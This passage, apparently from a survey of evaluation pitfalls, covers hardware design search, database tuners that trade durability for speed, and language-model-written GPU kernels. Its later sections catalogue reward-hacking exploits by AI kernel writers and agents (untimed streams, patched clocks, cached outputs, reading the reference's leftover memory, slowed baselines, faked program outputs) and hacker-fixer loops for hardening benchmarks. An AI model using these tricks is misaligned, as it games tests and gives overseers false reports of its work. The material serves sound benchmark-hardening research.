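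A restricted encoding prevents the violation from the start. *gem5 Co-Pilot* (Fu, Manley and Alian, 2025) gave a language model lists of allowed values for five cache properties, such as sizes from 128 KiB to 2 MiB. Any value chosen from these lists is within range. Lists could not enforce the paper's limit on power, because power depends on all five choices together and has to be calculated for each design.

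Sharan and colleagues applied the same idea to memory bandwidth, so that the evaluator always used a fixed value and ignored any other. When a second language model, which reviewed the agent's designs, recommended raising the bandwidth, the agent read the evaluator's code and found that the value was fixed. The search therefore couldn't make designs faster by using more bandwidth than the comparison allowed.

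Encodings can also enforce relations between parameters. A designer who wants each cache level to be at least as large as the one before can have the search choose the first level's size and then a multiplier of at least one for each later level. Wang and colleagues did not state or enforce this convention in their cache experiments, and one of the nine winning designs broke it. This result is weak evidence about the agent, since about 85% of random designs follow the convention. A design that breaks it may still be possible to build, but if the user considers such designs unacceptable, the evaluator has to check for them.

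But encodings also exclude whatever the designer wrongly assumed was useless. Kumar and colleagues warn that narrowing the space by hand can leave out high-performing designs. It makes sense to encode simple ranges, reject designs that break calculated limits, and use penalties only to guide the search, then check that the winning design is legal.

### Unequal tuning and unequal bills

Even when every design is legal, a comparison between search algorithms can be unfair. Each algorithm has its own settings, such as the number of candidates per round. *ArchGym* (2023), an open-source framework for testing machine-learning methods on hardware design, reports a "hyperparameter lottery", in which an algorithm's ranking depends on how well its settings happen to suit the task.

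Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and changing their settings moves the final result by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5%. If a researcher takes the best of 20 settings for a new algorithm but tries only one for its rival, the new algorithm will lead by about 9% on average. Its better result may be real, but the rival could have gained as much from the same tuning. ArchGym makes a fair comparison possible by giving all algorithms a standard interface to the same design problem, but researchers still have to tune each algorithm a similar amount.

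They also have to count the time each search takes in the same way. Kumar and colleagues report that PRIME needed 7% of the evolutionary search's simulation time on MobileNetEdgeTPU. For PRIME, they count only the time to run the trained surrogate and leave out the simulations that produced the log. That is reasonable for a team that already has the log, but not for one starting without it.

Counting the simulations used to train a predictor can reverse a comparison between search methods. DOSA relies on a predictor trained on 72,701 simulations of 65 types of neural-network layer. Wang and colleagues divided those simulations among the 65 types, added DOSA's seven final simulations, and got about 1,125 per layer. Their agent used an average of 31, roughly 37 times fewer. But if the predictor already exists, DOSA needs only seven new simulations per layer, less than a quarter of the agent's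 average. Wang and colleagues give both figures and argue for the inclusive count, because a new simulator would need a new predictor.

When the agent and DOSA had the same buffer limits, they found designs of similar quality. Wang and colleagues measured energy multiplied by running time, where lower is better, and treated differences within 5% as ties. The agent won on 9 layers, tied on 13 and lost on 2. On one of those 2, its result was more than twice DOSA's.

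For a single chip that had to run all 24 layers, the researchers reran DOSA and got a better result than they had estimated from its original paper. DOSA's rerun score was 15% higher (worse) than the agent's. With the older estimate, the gap would have been about 51%, and most of the agent's apparent advantage would have come from an outdated baseline.

### A workspace with a record of every attempt

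AgentDSE gives the agent an ordinary folder of files. One file lists the parameters, their ranges and their constraints, and others describe the workload and hardware. The agent writes a design into a candidate file and runs a script that validates the design, calls the simulator and returns the measurements. The folder also stores every evaluation, the best design so far, the remaining budget and the agent's notes.

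A complete history lets a reviewer count how many designs the agent tried, see when the score jumped and repeat the evaluation just before the jump. The notes can also show what caused a gain. In one cache search, the agent found a fast design with two new features, then ran one simulation without one of them, a prefetcher. Instructions per cycle fell from 0.405 to 0.329, so the prefetcher accounted for much of the speed.

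The paper argues that these records can expose simulator errors, but its case studies do not include a false gain caught this way. The records also can't show that the simulator is right. If the stated constraints omit a real limit, the workspace will record designs that look legal but that nobody can build. Because the scoring scripts are in the same folder as the candidate file, a careful user would make them read-only and score the winner again elsewhere.

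## Database tuners that gain speed by giving up safety

A database server has hundreds of configuration parameters, often called knobs. They control how much memory it uses for caching, how many tasks it runs at once and how often it writes data to storage. Setting them by hand is slow, partly because changing one can alter the effect of another, so researchers have built automatic tuners. These optimisers score each configuration by the database's throughput (transactions per second) or latency (the time each request takes) on a test workload.

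Most database tuners measure a real database on real hardware, so they have no simulator errors to exploit. But a speed test doesn't measure what happens to the data when the power fails. A parameter setting that makes the database faster by weakening the protection of its data therefore improves the score, with no penalty for the added risk.

### How a commit survives a power cut

A transaction is a group of changes that must succeed or fail together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. Once a client commits a transaction and the database confirms it, the changes should be permanent. PostgreSQL's *Reliability and the Write-Ahead Log*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, requires committed data to be in storage that survives a power cut or an operating-system failure. A durable commit works like this:

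1. The server changes the data in memory and adds a record of each change to a log.
2. When the client commits, the server passes the log to the operating system, which may still be holding it in memory.
3. The server asks the operating system to flush the log, which means forcing it onto permanent storage, and waits.
4. The server confirms the transaction to the client.
5. Later, the server writes the changed data itself to storage. After a crash, it uses the log to redo any changes that had not got that far.

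The log must reach permanent storage before the changed data does (Drake, 2022, *The Write Ahead Log*). Otherwise a crash could leave half a transfer on disk with no log record to repair it.

Two PostgreSQL parameters relax this procedure, with very different risks. Turning off `fsync` stops the server from forcing writes to storage, so log and data writes can reach it in any order. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a crash of the hardware or operating system could then cause "arbitrarily bad corruption". The setting applies to every transaction on the server.

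With `synchronous_commit` off, the database confirms a transaction before flushing its log to storage. The log still reaches storage in the right order a moment later, so a crash can erase the last few confirmed transactions but leaves the database consistent. In the bank example, a recent transfer might be missing from both accounts, whereas with `fsync` off the money might have left one account without reaching the other.

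### What skipping the flush is worth

If one flush takes 2 ms, a single client that commits one transaction at a time cannot exceed 500 commits per second, however well the rest of the database performs. Turning off the flush removes that limit. The table assumes that each transaction also needs 0.5 ms of other work:

| Time per flush | Limit from the flush alone | Commits per second with the flush | Without the flush | Apparent gain |
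|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 1,667 | 2,000 | 1.2 times |
| 2 ms | 500 | 400 | 2,000 | 5 times |
| 8.3 ms | 120 | 114 | 2,000 | 18 times |

The database does the same 0.5 ms of work in every row, so none of the gain comes from a more efficient database. The gain is largest on slow storage. The last row uses the average write latency that *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services* (Van Aken, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports from measurements on a bank's shared disks, although a flush may take more or less time than an average write.

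A tuner can also exceed the limit legitimately. When several clients commit at about the same time, one flush can cover all of them, so 20 clients sharing 2 ms flushes could reach 10,000 commits per second. PostgreSQL's `commit_delay` parameter makes the server wait briefly before flushing so that more transactions can share the flush. A tuner might get the same throughput from a good `commit_delay` as from turning off `fsync`, and the score would not show which one it had used.

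A crash is unlikely during the test. If a server loses power once a year, the chance that it does so during a given five-minute run is about 1 in 105,000.

### Parameters that the tuner may not touch

*Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning* (Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, 2017) describes OtterTune, an influential early tuner that used a ban list. OtterTune learned from more than 30,000 trials for each of three database systems and used a surrogate model to choose each new configuration. For workloads of short transactions, it ran each configuration for five minutes and tried to reduce the latency that 99% of requests stay below. Its configurations had 58 to 94% lower latency than the default settings or those from other tuning tools.

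Van Aken and colleagues kept a list of forbidden parameters for each database version. The administrator saw the list before tuning began and could add to it. It was meant for parameters that make no sense to tune, such as file locations, and for those that could have serious consequences, such as data loss. The researchers considered automatically detecting parameters that could lose data to be outside the scope of their work.

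A ban list is very easy to enforce, but someone has to know which parameters belong on it. That job keeps growing, because the number of parameters roughly tripled in PostgreSQL and rose almost sixfold in MySQL, another open-source database, over 15 years. The list also can't simply exclude everything related to storage, because the method for flushing data was among the four most influential MySQL parameters in OtterTune's ranking, and changing it doesn't necessarily weaken durability.

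The 2021 study tested OtterTune at the bank Société Générale, on a copy of an Oracle database that tracks support tickets. Oracle has more than 400 parameters, but the algorithms tuned at most 40, which an administrator had chosen. The best configuration cut the database's total processing time by 45% compared with the bank's own settings. The three parameters that mattered most were the sizes of two memory caches and the version of the query optimiser, none of which affects durability.

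This is good evidence that a tuner can find large gains without weakening durability. But over 90% of the queries only read data, so skipping flushes would have gained less speed here than in TPC-C, the standard benchmark in earlier studies, where 46% of queries write data. How much speed a tuner can gain by giving up durability therefore depends partly on the workload its designers choose.

### Configurations that fail during the test

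A run can expose some dangerous settings if the evaluator scores the failure correctly. Oracle refuses to start when certain memory parameters exceed the machine's memory. But it allocates its main cache gradually, so an oversized cache can pass the start-up checks and crash the database partway through the workload.

A crash can even look like an improvement. Van Aken and colleagues were minimising total processing time, and a run that stops early uses less of it. A run that needs 16,000 seconds of processing but crashes a quarter of the way through might record only 4,000. They therefore gave every failed configuration a score twice as bad as the worst one seen so far. Unlike a mild penalty on chip area, this ensures that no failed candidate can win. When they stopped a run after 45 minutes, they scaled up its measurements according to the share of transactions completed.

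The performance of the same configuration on the same virtual machine could vary as much as fourfold over several months, probably because of other users' load on the shared disks. To keep the baseline comparable, the team reran the bank's settings and the tuned configurations one after another, three times on each of three machines.

The size of a tuner's gain also depends on the baseline settings. On TPC-C, MySQL 5.6 processed 113 transactions per second with its default settings and 1,495 with one of the tuned configurations, a 13-fold gain. But changing just two parameters as the manual recommends gave 1,514 transactions per second.

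### Safe online tuning

Tuning a live database is riskier than tuning a copy, because every bad trial affects users. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, designed OnlineTune for this purpose. It treats a configuration as safe if the database performs at least as well as it does with its default settings. For each candidate θ under current conditions *c*, a model predicts an average performance μ and an uncertainty σ. The candidate passes only if

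μ(θ, c) − β · σ(θ, c) > τ

where τ is the default performance and β sets how cautious the test is. OnlineTune starts with small changes around a configuration known to be safe and widens the search after successes. It also applies rules from human experts, such as a limit on total memory.

In tests that tuned 40 MySQL parameters over 400 three-minute intervals, other tuners chose configurations worse than the default in 22.2 to 97.8% of intervals and caused several system failures. OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5% fewer bad choices and caused no failures, and its configurations processed 16.2 to 21.9% more work than the administrators' settings. Its caution sacrificed little performance. With an unchanging workload, it found a better configuration than an ordinary tuner of the same type on two of three benchmarks and a slightly worse one on the third.

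This definition of safety protects speed and availability but has no term for data loss. With a default of 400 transactions per second and β = 2, a modest improvement predicted at 420 ± 20 fails the test, because 420 − 40 is below 400. Turning off the flush, predicted at 2,000 ± 300, passes easily. OnlineTune tunes only parameters that can change without a restart, but this restriction doesn't exclude MySQL's main durability setting, `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit`.

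An expert rule could forbid the change, but OnlineTune may relax its rules. If a rule repeatedly blocks configurations that the model ranks highly, the tuner ignores the rule for a trial, and after enough successful trials it loosens the rule permanently. This makes sense for a rule of thumb about cache size, but a durability rule could be loosened wrongly, because every trial without a crash would count as evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues let users set how much evidence each rule needs before it loosens, but a durability rule should never loosen.

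### Tuners that use language models

Newer tuners use language models to draw on written advice as well as measurements. *MCTuner* (2025) collects descriptions and recommended ranges from manuals, web pages and the model's own knowledge, then has the model filter out unreliable advice. Such a tuner could find PostgreSQL's warning about `fsync`, but it would have to treat it as a prohibition. The models that designed cache policies sometimes ignored even explicit limits in their prompts.

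*Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a tuner that studies the database's source code and turns its findings into rules by looking for changes that consistently improve performance under similar conditions. The paper calls judging the reliability of tuning knowledge an open problem. For example, turning off `fsync` on a write-heavy workload would improve performance almost every time, so it would look like an excellent rule if judged only by consistency, even though it gives up durability.

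Checks on a model's output may cover only its form. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives examples of tuners that require answers in a standard data format or forbid the value "None". The setting `fsync = off` would pass both checks.

These tuners also differ in which parameters they may change. AgentTune first selects database parameters and narrows their ranges, which leaves an administrator with a short list to review. *AgenticDB* (2026) keeps a broad range of parameters and can also change operating-system ones. A ban list for such a tuner would have to cover operating-system settings that affect whether a flush reaches the disk. There is little published evidence on how often language-model tuners propose unsafe durability settings, so it is safer to enforce safe settings outside the model.

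### Fixed values and crash tests

Banning a tuner from changing a parameter only keeps that parameter at its current value. If someone turned off `fsync` on a test server to load data faster and forgot to turn it back on, the ban would leave it off. A stricter method is to set every known durability parameter to a stated value, for the baseline and all candidates, and read the values back from the running server before each test.

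The values should also match those the user will run. If both sides skip the flush, the comparison is fair, but the result may not carry over to a system that flushes. In the earlier example, a tuner that halves the non-flush work from 0.5 to 0.25 ms doubles throughput when the flush is off, from 2,000 to 4,000 commits per second. With a 2 ms flush, the same improvement raises throughput from 400 to 444 commits per second, or 11%.

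Fixed values cover only the parameters that someone thought to fix, so a crash test is a useful second check. A client on another machine records every transaction the database confirms, and the tester cuts the server's power mid-workload. After a restart, the tester looks for missing transactions and damaged data.

Killing the database program is not enough to test `fsync`, because the operating system keeps running and can still finish the writes. PostgreSQL's documentation likewise attributes the risk of corruption to a system crash, not to a failure of PostgreSQL itself. A single power cut may also miss a fault. If a fault shows up in one crash out of five, ten crashes will reveal it about 89% of the time.

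Repeating the crash test for every candidate would be slow. In the 2017 study, restarting and preparing the database took about a minute for MySQL and three minutes for PostgreSQL, so ten crashes could take longer than the five-minute speed test. As with the circuit test for cache policies, it makes sense to crash only the finalists and check fixed values on every candidate. The crashes should happen on a copy because they could destroy data.

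Memory needs a separate test, with the caches full and as many clients as the database will ever serve. A 16 GB machine with a 13 GB cache has 3 GB left. Twenty clients using 32 MB each for sorting fit easily, since they need only 0.6 GB, but a hundred would need 3.2 GB.

### When less durability is acceptable

Some users can reasonably choose to give up durability. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends turning off `synchronous_commit` for noncritical transactions in many situations, because it gives much of the speed of turning off `fsync` without the risk of corruption. A website's operator, for example, may not mind losing the last second of page-view counts. Even `fsync = off` can be reasonable for a temporary copy of a database that the owner can rebuild from other data.

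The same value can therefore be legal for one user and illegal for another, so the user has to state the requirement before the search starts:

| Requirement | `fsync` | `synchronous_commit` |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every confirmed transaction | on | on |
| May lose the latest transactions, but must stay consistent | on | on or off |
| May lose the whole database, because the owner can rebuild it | on or off | on or off |

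`synchronous_commit` can differ between transactions, so a bank could apply the first row to payments and the second to page views in the same database. `fsync` applies to the whole server, so it has to be set for the strictest requirement there.

Even when the user accepts a weaker durability setting, the baseline should use it too. For example, if the old configuration handles 400 transactions per second with full durability and the tuned one handles 2,200 with the weaker setting, the tuner appears to have made the database 5.5 times as fast. But if the old configuration reaches 2,000 with the weaker setting, the tuner's other changes have added only 10%.

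## GPU kernels that beat the timer or an unequal baseline

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and performs one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. AI models run as long sequences of kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and use. Few programmers can write very fast kernels, so researchers have turned to language models for help. Unlike a database tuner, which only changes settings, a kernel optimiser submits its own code, and evaluators often run that code in the same process as the timer.

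### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench is a widely used set of tasks for testing such models. Each task gives the model a short program in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and asks for a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The 250 main tasks comprise 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete networks (Level 3). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, evaluated each kernel as follows:

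1. The evaluator compiles the kernel.
2. It runs the kernel on random inputs and checks that the output matches PyTorch's within a small tolerance.
3. It runs the kernel three times to warm up the GPU, then times ten more runs and takes the average.
4. It divides PyTorch's time by the kernel's time to get the speed-up.

A speed-up of 2 means the kernel takes half as long as PyTorch, and a speed-up below 1 means it is slower. The ratio has no upper limit, so a reward based on it can be very large. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model of the same name on 180 KernelBench tasks. The reward was zero for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speed-up for a correct one. A kernel that did the work in half the time would earn 2.3, but one that skipped the work, finished in a thousandth of the time and was still judged correct would earn 1,000.3.

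An exploit can become common during training even if it gives no speed-up. In early experiments with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues often saw kernels that copied the PyTorch program or fell back on it when their own code failed. Such a kernel runs at about PyTorch's speed and receives a reward of about 1.3, while a failed attempt at a real kernel receives none. The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, but it still rewrote only the easy operations in a chain and left the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operators. The finished model solved 82% of the test tasks, compared with 56% for its starting model, and raised the mean speed-up from 0.53 to 1.10.

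### False times

A GPU works through its tasks in queues called streams. The program that launches a kernel doesn't wait for it to finish, so the usual timer puts markers before and after the kernel in the default stream. If the candidate sends its work to another stream, the GPU passes both markers almost at once while the calculation is still running. The answer may be ready by the time the evaluator checks it, so the kernel can still pass. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of this exploit in 82 of 250 runs of CUDA-L1, another system trained to write kernels.

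A candidate can also postpone the work by returning an object that looks like an array of numbers but calculates them only when the evaluator compares it with the reference, after the clock has stopped.

Other candidates do the calculation once and reuse the answer. If the timing loop passes the same input ten times, a kernel can store its first output under the input's memory address and return the stored copy on later runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a kernel's work was recorded for replay but the recording missed the arithmetic. The recording pass produced a correct answer and passed the check, but every timed replay was empty.

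Python also lets a running program replace its own functions, including the clock. A candidate can install a clock that always returns zero, or slow down the baseline. In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, an agent searched the program's memory for the reference model and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speed-up.

A kernel can run faster by calculating less precisely than the task requires. It might convert 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, calculate with those, and convert the result back.

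Lin and colleagues, at NVIDIA, counted such exploits while their own agents optimised kernels for a benchmark of 235 problems. Their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of a total of about 4,060:

| Source of the false speed | Submissions flagged | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Check that the functions are still the originals |
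| Work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% | Ban additional streams |
| Reused outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Copy the inputs to new addresses for every run |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Count threads, repeat the correctness test with new inputs |

A language model also reviewed each submission's code before it ran. The counts depend on the agents and checks used, and the paper does not report how many flags were mistaken. Even so, exploits were too frequent to dismiss as freak events. At this rate, a search that tried 20 kernels for one problem would produce about three that needed rejecting. The checks must also remain in the program that runs, unlike the assertion that the compiler removed from ChampSim.

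### A correct answer left in memory

Another exploit takes the answer from the evaluator. It works like this:

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch reference, which writes the correct output to GPU memory.
2. The evaluator finishes with that memory and releases it, but nothing erases the numbers.
3. The candidate asks for an empty block of the same size, and PyTorch's memory manager hands it the block it has just released.
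4. The candidate writes nothing and returns the block, which still contains the correct output.

A faulty kernel can pass the correctness test and take almost no time. Zhong and colleagues list this fault among the known KernelBench exploits and trace one example, a kernel meant to multiply triangular matrices, to the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's kernel-writing system. The system's six developers later published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that varies the starting conditions and measures running time in several ways.

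Running the reference and the candidate in separate processes prevents the candidate from reading the correct answer from the reference's released memory. A simpler partial fix is to overwrite the reference's output with meaningless numbers before releasing its memory. More test inputs would not help if the evaluator ran the reference first every time, since each new correct answer would also be left in memory.

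The AI CUDA Engineer also returned a constant output on a Level 2 task, but the fault was in the task. The task normalises a set of numbers to have a mean of zero and then takes their mean, so the correct output is always zero. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and returned zeros, for reported speed-ups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Those kernels are correct, and a good compiler could make the same simplification. But the speed-ups don't measure skill in writing kernels, so the researchers removed the three tasks.

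### Speeds that the hardware cannot reach

A kernel can't finish before the GPU has had time to do the arithmetic and move the data. Lin and colleagues calculate this lower limit for each problem, which they call the speed of light:

T_min = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

The minimum run time, T_min, is the larger of the time needed to move the data and the time needed to do the calculations, because a GPU can do both at once. A measured time below T_min is evidence of an exploit or of a mistake in T_min itself.

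Zhang and colleagues report a false 374-fold speed-up on ReLU, a task that replaces every negative number with zero. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 four-byte numbers, so reading it and writing the output moves about 12.9 GB. That takes at least 2.7 ms at the H200 GPU's bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. A genuine 374-fold speed-up would mean that PyTorch took about a second on an operation the hardware can do in 2.7 ms. The kernel had returned its input unchanged. It passed the test because KernelBench drew all the inputs from between 0 and 1, so there were no negative numbers to replace.

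Lin and colleagues also use the limit in their score, where T_k is the kernel's time and T_b the baseline's:

S = (T_b − T_min) / [(T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)]

If T_min is 50 microseconds and T_b is 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. Unlike a plain speed-up, the score stays between 0 and 1 as long as the measured time is possible. An exploit that produced a reading of 10 microseconds would score 5. The evaluator must therefore check for impossible times before calculating the score, and the NVIDIA team sends such cases for review. The team does not report how many exploits it found this way.

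Comparing a kernel's speed with the limit doesn't reveal a false gain if the kernel still appears slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues found kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time. An exploit could make such a kernel appear several times faster without reaching an impossible speed. The limit can also be wrong, because the team's program calculates it from the sizes of the arrays and ignores their contents. If a task's answer is always zero, a legitimate kernel that simply returns zeros would beat the limit.

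### A baseline without TF32

Some speed-ups are inflated by a slow baseline rather than by a trick in the candidate. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices quickly. They can process 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which keeps the numbers' full range but rounds them to fewer digits. TF32 can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. KernelBench left it off in the baseline, although a PyTorch user can switch it on with one line of code.

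Suppose a matrix multiplication takes PyTorch 8 ms without TF32 and 2 ms with it. A candidate that uses TF32 and takes 2.2 ms has a speed-up of 3.6 over PyTorch without TF32, but 0.91 over PyTorch with it. The candidate may simply call cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses for matrix multiplication.

A candidate kernel can also make the comparison unequal itself, by switching TF32 on for its own run and off before the baseline runs. Zhong and colleagues report that at least nine out of ten Level 1 results sampled from the public archive of CUDA Agent, another kernel-writing system, fitted this pattern.

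Zhang and colleagues measured how much a TF32 baseline would change results like those already published. They had seven language models write five kernels for each task and kept the fastest correct one. They also added hidden correctness tests that multiplied the original inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged when the shape matched the benchmark's and otherwise ran correct code. A test with differently shaped inputs would therefore have missed it.

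With both the hidden tests and the TF32 baseline, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model averaged above 1 at any level. On Level 2, where matrix multiplication dominates, the TF32 baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the baseline lowered it to 0.90.

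These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a single extreme result. If 99 kernels matched PyTorch and one had a false 374-fold speed-up, the geometric mean would be 1.06, but the ordinary average would be 4.7.

Despite the average of 0.88, GPT-5.5 was faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but its slow kernels outweighed its fast ones. The baseline could also have been stronger. PyTorch ran each operation separately, although its compiler can fuse several into one kernel, which avoids storing intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues left the compiler out because it fails on some programs and because they wanted to correct the existing benchmark. They expect that it would have widened the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

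The TF32 baseline may also have made some comparisons unfair to the generated kernels. On one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5's fused kernel reached only 0.21 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that fusion saves little time when multiplication takes up most of the runtime. But they estimate PyTorch's time at about 0.95 ms, which puts the kernel at about 4.5 ms, and a small saving can't explain such a large slowdown. Running the kernel's multiplication without TF32 could explain it. The paper describes TF32 as a setting for the reference and doesn't make clear whether it also applied when a candidate called the same library. It would be fairer to time both sides with TF32 on, and then both with it off.

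The researchers ran one comparison at matching precision, with both sides using BF16, a 16-bit format that runs on Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's average on Level 2 rose to 1.63, so the model can write kernels that beat a baseline at the same precision. Part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks counted, because the average includes only correct kernels and the share of tasks solved fell from 99% to 84.5%.

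Changing which kernels count as correct can greatly change a model's average. When Zhang and colleagues made the limit on numerical error ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The stricter test excluded tasks that add up many numbers, where small rounding differences are normal. The model's kernels for those tasks happened to be slow, so excluding them raised the average. A fair comparison of two evaluation rules should therefore include the average on the tasks that count under both.

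### The 453 kernels that survived

After these changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read each kernel's code and look for shortcuts. Both models had also written some of the kernels.

| Result of the audit | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither model flagged it | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
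| Both flagged it, and the researchers judged it legitimate | 2 |
| Both flagged it, and the researchers confirmed it | 4 |

The two legitimate kernels were written for arrays of one size. This is normal in CUDA, because a fixed size lets the compiler plan how to use the GPU's fastest memory. A user who always runs the same network gets the full benefit.

One of the four confirmed exploits calculated an error measure over a table of about a billion random predictions. It matched the correct answers to rows instead of columns, but the average was almost the same because all the numbers were random. Its speed-up was 8.3x. Another exploit replaced a normalising calculation with a constant that happened to be right for the test data. A third started a network from zeros instead of random values, for a gain of only 2%.

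The remaining kernel is harder to classify. Its task was to compute the running product of the numbers in each row. The test inputs were mostly small fractions, so the product shrank to exactly zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The kernel stopped there and left the rest of the row as zeros, for a speed-up of 4.3. This is correct for finite inputs, since zero times any finite number is zero. With inputs close to 1, the kernel would still be correct but would have to do far more of the work, so the speed-up comes mostly from unrepresentative test inputs.

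The count of four out of 453, under 1%, is probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues left out kernels that only one model flagged. They describe most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged as disputes over special cases, such as how to handle invalid numbers. But they describe the eight that only Claude flagged as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance on the hidden tests. Adding those eight would raise the total to 12, or 2.6%.

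For the four confirmed cases, the researchers had the models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs or sizes, and the exploits did not return. Hiding the sizes everywhere would also prevent legitimate kernels that depend on them.

### When lower precision is a fair choice

Lower precision was the most common exploit in NVIDIA's count, yet Zhang and colleagues added a form of it to their baseline. These decisions are compatible because many neural networks work just as well with fewer digits, and their users already run them that way. Lower precision becomes cheating when the task requires more precision than the candidate delivers, or when only the candidate uses the faster arithmetic.

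A correctness test may not show whether a kernel's precision is sufficient. FP16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent numbers above 65,504. A kernel that squares its inputs in FP16 will pass a test on numbers between 0 and 1, but it will return infinity for an input of 300, whose square is 90,000. The test inputs need to cover the range the user expects.

Researchers use different rules to decide whether a lower-precision kernel is legitimate. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision inside a kernel if the inputs and outputs keep the required formats and the result meets a tight error limit. Zhong and colleagues set their threshold for a successful attack high enough to exclude a few TF32 kernels that were 10 to 12 times as fast as the baseline, because they considered those kernels arguably legitimate.

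A user can avoid the dispute by stating, before the search starts, which number formats are permitted and how much numerical error is allowed. If the user permits TF32, the baseline should use it too. Similarly, if a database optimiser may use a weaker durability setting, the baseline database should have the same setting.

### Hacker and fixer agents

Experts developed most of the defences so far by blocking exploits they had seen. Zhong and colleagues tried to automate this work. They first had three language models look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. In 323 tasks (16%), at least one shortcut passed. One task required an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The agent instead replaced the program that reports the sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. The researchers published the 323 tasks and 3,632 records of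 successful attacks as the Terminal Wrench dataset. They had told the models to cheat, so the 16% measures how many tasks were vulnerable, not how often agents cheat on their own.

Their method for repairing an evaluator repeats three steps:

1. A hacker agent tries to get a high score without doing the task. It has up to three attempts.
2. A fixer agent reads the successful attack and changes the evaluator to block it.
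3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new evaluator rejects the honest solution, the loop discards the change.

The hacker could read the evaluator's code, which helped it find exploits that a later attacker without that access might also discover. The fixers shared their changes across tasks. In the KernelBench run on the 100 Level 1 tasks, the final evaluator for the first task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

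For a separate test, the researchers collected 15 cheating strategies from public reports and gave each as a hint to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one in the loop. Nine attempts per strategy produced 133 usable attacks. They also collected 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest solutions from the same model. An attack succeeded if it passed the correctness check and reported a speed-up of at least 12×. An honest solution had to pass with a speed-up of at least 0.5×.

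They generated these kernels once and scored the same set with every version of the evaluator:

| Evaluator for the first task | Hinted attacks that succeeded | Unhinted attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Final version from the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final version after a repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop blocked every attack in the set, but also every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's PyTorch reference as the solver in step 3. The reference never calls the standard PyTorch function for compiling a custom kernel, so the loop didn't detect when a fixer disabled that function. Another defence ran each trial in a new thread, which broke honest kernels that kept a connection to NVIDIA's library from one trial to the next.

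After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest kernel that the evaluator had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This restored the honest solutions without readmitting any of the attacks. On an earlier version of the evaluator, from the fifth iteration, the same repair raised the success rate of hinted attacks from 5% to 41%, presumably because the checks it relaxed were still blocking most of them. An evaluator therefore needs a fresh round of attacks after every repair, even one meant only to help honest users.

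Scoring a fixed set of attacks makes the versions of the evaluator directly comparable. Zhong and colleagues argue that new attacks on each version would have been equivalent, because the attackers had no access to the evaluator's code and got no feedback. That holds for an attacker who submits once and learns nothing, but the fixed set doesn't test an optimiser that reads its score after every attempt and can adapt to the new checks.

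The zeros are also only limited evidence that attacks fail. With no successes in 49 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. A kernel with a false fivefold speed-up would count as a failed attack, although it could easily win a search in which honest gains are 10 or 20%. The hacker inside the loop, which could read the evaluator, was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 iterations.

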